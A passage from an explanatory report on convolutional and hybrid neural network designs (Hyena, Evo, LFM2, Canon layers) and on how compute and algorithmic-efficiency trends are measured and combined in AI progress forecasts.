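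In support of this, they proved that attention can solve the task with a fixed number of layers and parameters, regardless of sequence length. For gated convolutions with fixed filters, they constructed a solution whose parameters grow roughly in proportion to length. A smaller solution might exist, so the evidence that width has to grow comes mainly from the experiments. When the researchers let the filter depend on the input, so that it peaked at the distance where a match occurred, the necessary width hardly grew with length. This supports the view that fixed filters cause the difficulty.

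Arora and colleagues then added attention to three layers of BaseConv, a minimal gated convolutional network they had designed for their theoretical analysis. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on the Pile for networks of about 360 million parameters.

| Network | All tokens | Recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 |
| Long convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 |
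| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| BaseConv, attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |
| BaseConv, attention only at tokens that appeared earlier in the text | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| BaseConv, attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |

The hybrid with full attention in three layers outperformed the transformer and used 18% fewer operations. Restricting attention to repeated tokens kept most of the benefit, while attention at random tokens gave none. Such a hybrid therefore seems to need attention mainly for recall, and convolutions can handle much of the rest of the computation. These models were small and were trained on only 10 billion tokens each, but hybrids also scaled better than transformers or Hyena alone in the study of over 500 language models mentioned earlier.

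### Genome models

Genome models learn to predict sequences of nucleotides, the four "letters" of DNA, much as language models learn to predict text. Long convolutions suit DNA because useful context can stretch over many thousands of nucleotides and a change to a single one can matter. Transformers often shorten the sequence by grouping letters. For example, the Nucleotide Transformer reads 10,026 nucleotides as 1,671 tokens of six letters each, according to *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*. This grouping cuts the number of attention scores by a factor of 36, but the model no longer handles single letters separately.

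HyenaDNA used one token per nucleotide and replaced all attention with Hyena layers. It handled up to a million tokens, about 500 times as many as the transformers of its time, according to the review *Transformer models in genomics*. It was competitive with two genome transformers on several tests and had far fewer parameters.

Its successor, Evo, uses a hybrid design called StripedHyena. Hyena layers do most of the computation, and a few attention layers help the model store and use information from its context, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. Evo has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides from 2.7 million microbial genomes, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*. Its developers trained it first on stretches of 8,192 nucleotides and then on stretches of 131,072.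 At the longer length, a full attention layer computes about 17 billion scores per head, whereas the work in Hyena layers grows almost in proportion to length.

Long context is useful in bacteria because genes with related functions tend to sit close together. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used this to design new genes by giving Evo the DNA that usually surrounds genes of the desired kind. The study shows what a hybrid can do, but not that a transformer couldn't do the same. Evo's developers found better evidence for hybrids by training about 300 small models of four designs on DNA. The transformers predicted DNA sequences less accurately at every compute budget.

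Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, uses a later version of the same design. It has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The training data grew to about 9 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life, including animals and plants. The context length grew to one million tokens, with each token still representing one nucleotide.

### LFM2 and short convolutions

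Short convolutions are also used to make small language models run quickly on phones and laptops. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such models, trained on 10 to 12 trillion tokens. To choose the design, the company trained many candidate networks, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop. The candidates included attention, short convolutions, and several kinds of recurrent layer.

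The search repeatedly selected networks made mostly of gated convolutions with a kernel of 3, plus some attention layers:

| Model | Parameters | Convolution layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M, 700M and 1.2B | 350 million to 1.2 billion | 10 | 6 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 22 | 8 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 8.3 billion, of which 1.5 billion are active for each token | 18 | 6 |

Each convolution covers the current token and the two before it, so ten of them reach only 20 tokens back. Information from further back has to pass through the six attention layers. Liquid AI found that adding recurrent layers didn't improve test scores and usually made the models slower or made them use more memory. Its engineers concluded that, on small devices, a few attention layers and short convolutions provide most of the benefit of more elaborate hybrids.

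The company also measured speed on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone, with all models compressed the same way. The table gives tokens per second for reading a prompt and for writing a continuation.

| Task | LFM2-1.2B | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 tokens | 335 | 377 | 229 | 140 |
| Reading 4,000 tokens | 222 | 295 | 130 | 98 |
| Writing after 1,000 tokens | 69.8 | 67.5 | 54.6 | 39.7 |
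| Writing after 4,000 tokens | 55.5 | 67.1 | 37.8 | 26.9 |

LFM2 was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as Meta's Llama and 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as the somewhat larger Qwen. But Google's Gemma, a transformer in which most attention layers cover only a short window, was faster than LFM2 in three of the four measurements. Convolution and restricted attention can therefore both make a small model fast. Liquid AI, which makes LFM2, ran all of these tests, and outsiders cannot repeat the search because the 50 quality tests it used are internal.

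### Canon layers

LFM2 replaces most attention layers with convolutions, but Canon layers add convolutions to a transformer and keep all its attention. Allen-Zhu, who introduced them in 2025 and named them after the musical form, argued that transformers waste attention on passing information between adjacent tokens. The first step of recall is an example, since it only copies each token into its neighbour. A Canon layer does this with a tiny convolution:

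$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position *t*, and each $w_j$ is a learned vector of weights. The layer adds a weighted sum of the vectors for the current token and the three before it. It can go in four places in each transformer layer: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward network; and inside that network.

In a test of copying 500 tokens, a transformer with one attention layer needed a width of at least 128. When either a second attention layer or a Canon layer, which is a convolution, was added, a width of 16 was enough.

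Allen-Zhu then tested Canon layers on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. In one task, the model gets a list of arrows between symbols, such as A→C and C→F, and must name the symbol *k* steps from a starting point without writing down the steps. Transformers trained on questions of up to eight steps scored close to zero at four steps, but with Canon layers they scored above 50% at eight steps. Canon layers also helped when each symbol was five to seven tokens long, more than the convolution covers. They helped on the other four tasks too, though less.

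The first results on real text were unclear because, at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, most gains from Canon layers were smaller than the differences between runs with different random seeds. Allen-Zhu therefore trained larger models with and without Canon layers on the same data in the same order, running each configuration at its two best learning rates. The table shows the results after a trillion tokens. MMLU is a test of exam-style questions, and the last column gives an estimate of how much less training text the model with Canon layers needed to match the other model's final MMLU score.

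| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks, without / with | MMLU, without / with | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 / 58.9 | 44.5 / 47.0 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 62.3 / 63.8 | 53.2 / 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 66.9 / 67.7 | 60.6 / 62.4 | 28% |

At every size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. The largest gain was in recall. When Allen-Zhu asked for a birth year stated somewhere among 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer answered correctly 39.8% of the time without Canon layers and 93.1% with them. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the parameters and, in an optimised program, 2% to 3% to the time of a training step.

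The baseline, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer, was strong and scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data for equally long. But the models with Canon layers also used a different setting for their position encoding, so their gains can't be attributed to the layers alone. The inventor of the layers also ran the tests, though the code and results are public.

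Canon layers do not replace attention. In the birth-year comparison described earlier, the recurrent network did far worse than the transformer even though both had Canon layers. However, adding Canon layers to recurrent networks erased a difference in benchmark scores between a simple design and a more elaborate one. Allen-Zhu concluded that the elaborate design's extra components may mainly mix neighbouring tokens. Liquid AI had reached a similar conclusion from its search.

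### General models in 2026

Some large general models now contain convolutions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced an open model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. The model was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* describes four convolutions with a kernel of 4 in each layer, two on the keys and values and two on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. These convolutions supplement attention that is itself mostly local. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, five layers attend to a sliding window for every one that attends to the whole text.

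Raschka notes that Thinking Machines Lab's release of Inkling includes no experiment that removes the convolutions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute. The company acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. Allen-Zhu lists a second open model with similar convolutions, Marin, which has 535 billion parameters. Some hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention, such as Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next, also have smaller convolutions inside their recurrent layers.

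Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest general models but publish little about how they build them. None has said whether its current leading model contains convolutions.

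## Measures of AI progress taken from each kind of network

People often sum up AI progress as a single rate, such as how fast compute grows in the largest training runs, or how fast the compute needed for a given result falls. Researchers first measured both rates on mostly convolutional systems. Later estimates come from language models, which are mostly recurrent networks and transformers. A rate measured on one group may not hold for the other.

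### The compute curve of 2018

The best-known compute trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated how many operations it took to train 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. The estimates rose more than 300,000-fold, with a fitted doubling time of 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold rise.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" estimated how much computation was used to train AI systems. It counted the operations directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips, the training time and the chips' rated speed, and assumed that the program used about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations). The estimates were intended to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

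Sorting the 15 systems by their main layers gives this count:

| Main design | Number | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 11 | AlexNet, Dropout, Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets, DQN, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNets, Xception, Neural Architecture Search, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero |
| Recurrent | 3 | Seq2Seq, DeepSpeech2, Neural Machine Translation |
| Not stated | 1 | Dota 1v1 |
| Transformer | 0 | |

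The transformer already existed when the curve ended. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which is the same analysis under the title of its chart, lists the transformer in an appendix of notable results that needed little compute. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero.

The systems on the curve also used their compute in different ways. AlexNet made 90 passes over one set of photographs, the architecture search trained 12,800 small image networks, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero generated their own training games. Architecture search and game generation are easy to spread over many chips, which OpenAI gave as one reason for the fast growth after 2016.

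Training compute has since grown more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates growth of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, compared with roughly tenfold in the 2018 analysis. Cost probably explains more of the slowdown than architecture does, and OpenAI had expected cost to limit the trend eventually. Extrapolating the 2018 rate into the years of large transformers would have overestimated five years' growth by a factor of about 30.

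### The compute needed for an old result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute newer networks need to match an older one. They trained 16 networks on ImageNet and recorded when each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. AlexNet needed 90 passes over the data at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The ratio is

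$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44$$

which amounts to a halving of the compute every 16 months. All 16 networks are convolutional.

The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have cut the gain from 44× to 30×. VGG-11, from 2014, was more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to match it, so it appears as a step backwards on this measure. With ResNet-50's accuracy as the target, the gain was 10× in four years, which means the compute needed halved every 17 months.

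Hernandez and Brown also compared the transformer with Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation network from 2014, and found that the transformer reached the same English-French score with 61 times less compute. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's public summary, lists this result with the gains on ImageNet, Go and the video game Dota 2. The 61× figure assumes that Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, but the 2018 analysis gives 7.3 × 10¹⁸, which would make the ratio 11. The estimates probably differ because the 2018 analysis left out ensembles, and Seq2Seq's best score came from five networks working together.

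Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published ImageNet results instead of retraining the networks. In their formula, a network's accuracy rises with its effective compute,

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute})$$

and with a similar term for data. A later publication date thus counts as extra compute, and the halving time in years is $\ln 2 \times \alpha_{\text{compute}} / \alpha_{\text{year}}$. Their estimates of 0.154 and 0.159 give about 8 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25.

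The sample runs from AlexNet through the ResNets to Vision Transformers, and the formula uses the same $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ for all of them. This treats both designs as scaling alike, and any advantage of the transformer becomes part of the yearly trend.

In an appendix, they estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Easy targets make progress look slow because an old network can reach them with a little more compute, while hard targets make it look very fast because an old network might need almost unlimited compute.

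In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a similar method to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months. Only 103 of the models were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×, but they did not directly observe a gain that large.

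Ho and colleagues also gave transformers a separate constant in the formula, and estimated that using a transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Because the exponents stayed the same for all designs, this figure hardly depends on scale, rising only from 6.6× at 10²² operations to 7.2× at 10²⁵. Versions of the formula that allowed the exponents to change fitted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They warn that recurrent and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scale.

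### Why crossing curves have no single ratio

An invented example shows what goes wrong when exponents differ. Suppose that with *C* GPU-hours of training, design A has an error of $C^{-1/4}$ and design B an error of $10\,C^{-1/2}$, both with a floor of zero. Solving for the compute that each needs gives:

| Target error | Design A (GPU-hours) | Design B (GPU-hours) | A's compute divided by B's |
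|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| 2% | 6,250,000 | 250,000 | 25 |
| 1% | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Which design is more efficient depends on the compute budget, so no single number can compare them. With 2,500 GPU-hours, B wastes three quarters of its compute, but with a million it is a hundred times more efficient than the other design.

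In general, if A's exponent is α, B's is β, and the curves cross at a budget of $C^*$, then A needs

$$\left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

times as much compute to match B at a budget of *C*. Only with equal exponents does "*N* times more efficient" hold at every budget.

Differing exponents can also make a measured advantage grow without any new invention. In the example, β/α is 2, so B's advantage is its budget divided by 10,000. If researchers keep B's design the same but train it with five times as much compute each year, its measured advantage over A also grows fivefold a year.

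Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. They extrapolate a gain of 77× at 2017 compute levels.

The estimated total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×, compared with 22,000× in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Replacing the LSTM contributes 352×, and a better balance between network size and training text contributes 3.7×. The other improvements together contribute 2.6× and help about equally at every scale. The total is a long extrapolation from small networks, and changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485× to about 36,000×.

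They also showed that the yearly rate depends on which network is used as the reference. They considered a series of transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays 2× as efficient as slightly older transformers, which is a growth rate of zero.

These results concern recurrent networks, so they are only indirect evidence about convolution. A single ratio is a fair summary for photographs, where the 2020 ResNets needed about twice the compute of Vision Transformers across a wide range of budgets, but it would be misleading for text, where the fitted slopes of the transformer and lightweight convolution differed.

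Converted to the same units, the efficiency estimates are:

| Source | Networks | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Convolutional, images | 16 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Convolutional and transformer, images | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5× (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Recurrent and transformer, text | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Recurrent and transformer, text | 11 | 2.1× |

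### Forecasts that combine the figures

In the paper that introduced the 44× figure, Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the "effective compute" of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million times. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by 25, the factor by which the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by 2018. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, but thought 25× was probably too low.

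The 25× reduction in training compute was measured on ShuffleNet, a small convolutional network that classifies photographs as well as AlexNet did. Hernandez and Brown applied it to the largest systems of the time, in which they included AlphaZero, the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five, and language models. Nobody had measured whether those systems, which used many thousands of times more compute, had seen a similar reduction. If compute scales with different exponents in the old and new designs, the true factor could be much larger or smaller.

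A reader can make the same leap without any arithmetic. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post about the 2018 analysis, says the curve at first seemed like evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. Most of the systems on that curve classified images or played games.

A more recent case is a forecast from the research organisation GovAI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of chips and staff. One condition is that efficiency must at least double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. To estimate this, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. The efficiency rate pools four estimates, here in logarithmic units, where 0.69 means a doubling every year:

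| Estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open language models at a fixed test score | 1.17 |
| Training compute for language models, from Ho and colleagues | 0.99 |
| Training compute for ImageNet networks, from Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 0.09 |
| **Pooled** | **0.92** |

With research effort growing at 0.86, the ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulated cases, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result is sensitive to the pooled figure, since the ratio falls to 1 if efficiency grows about 6% more slowly. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

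Tadepalli prefers the first estimate, because the model is about the cost of running AI researchers, and uses the other three as a check. The vision estimate equals the pooled value, so removing it would probably change the central result very little. But including it makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, since the three non-vision estimates are 1.17, 0.99 and 0.09. Other forecasts rely more on vision. In Tadepalli's list of published estimates for the same ratio, Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is based only on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's estimates differ by field, at 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models.

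The International AI Safety Report also applies a result from one field to AI as a whole. It cites a 2024 study for its estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. The range matches that of Ho and colleagues, who studied only language models, more than half of which were not transformers.

### The case for one trend, and its limits

The two designs can reasonably be treated together because both run on the same chips, learn by gradient descent and depend on investment from the same companies. A count of operations also means the same thing for both. Many improvements help both designs. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44× improvement to sparser layers, normalisation, residual connections, automated design search and better choices of network size, and describe these as relatively independent of the task. Transformers also use normalisation and residual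 connections.

The separate estimates also roughly agree. Ho and colleagues note that their rate for language falls within the interval for vision. When Google DeepMind trained a convolutional network on four billion images, the network matched Vision Transformers trained with similar compute. Two to three times a year is a reasonable rough guess for how fast a well-funded field improves with either design.

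The agreement between the two studies is weak evidence, because the interval for vision runs from 1.4-fold to 8-fold a year and would include almost any plausible rate. They also share an approach and two authors, Erdil and Besiroglu, so a flaw in the method would affect both.

Efficiency gains in convolutional networks and transformers aren't interchangeable, even when their rates are similar. Much of ShuffleNet's saving comes from a form of convolution that needs less compute, which doesn't reduce the compute used by a transformer's attention layers. Multiplying a gain from convolutional networks by the growth in transformer compute therefore assumes a saving that may not exist. Shared chips and investment explain why budgets grew for both designs, but they don't make the exponents equal.

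Models with equal scores on one measure may also differ in other abilities. In the ten-architecture comparison, the largest convolutional network predicted text as well as a much smaller transformer but did far worse at answering questions about a passage. An efficiency ratio based only on text prediction would not reflect that difference.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one estimate of capability, then measures progress by how much less compute a newer model needs for the same capability and how much more capability it gets from the same compute. Each number applies only at the level of capability or compute where researchers measure it. For cases where a single ratio means little, Hernandez and Brown recommended a simpler method, plotting the whole curve of performance against training compute.
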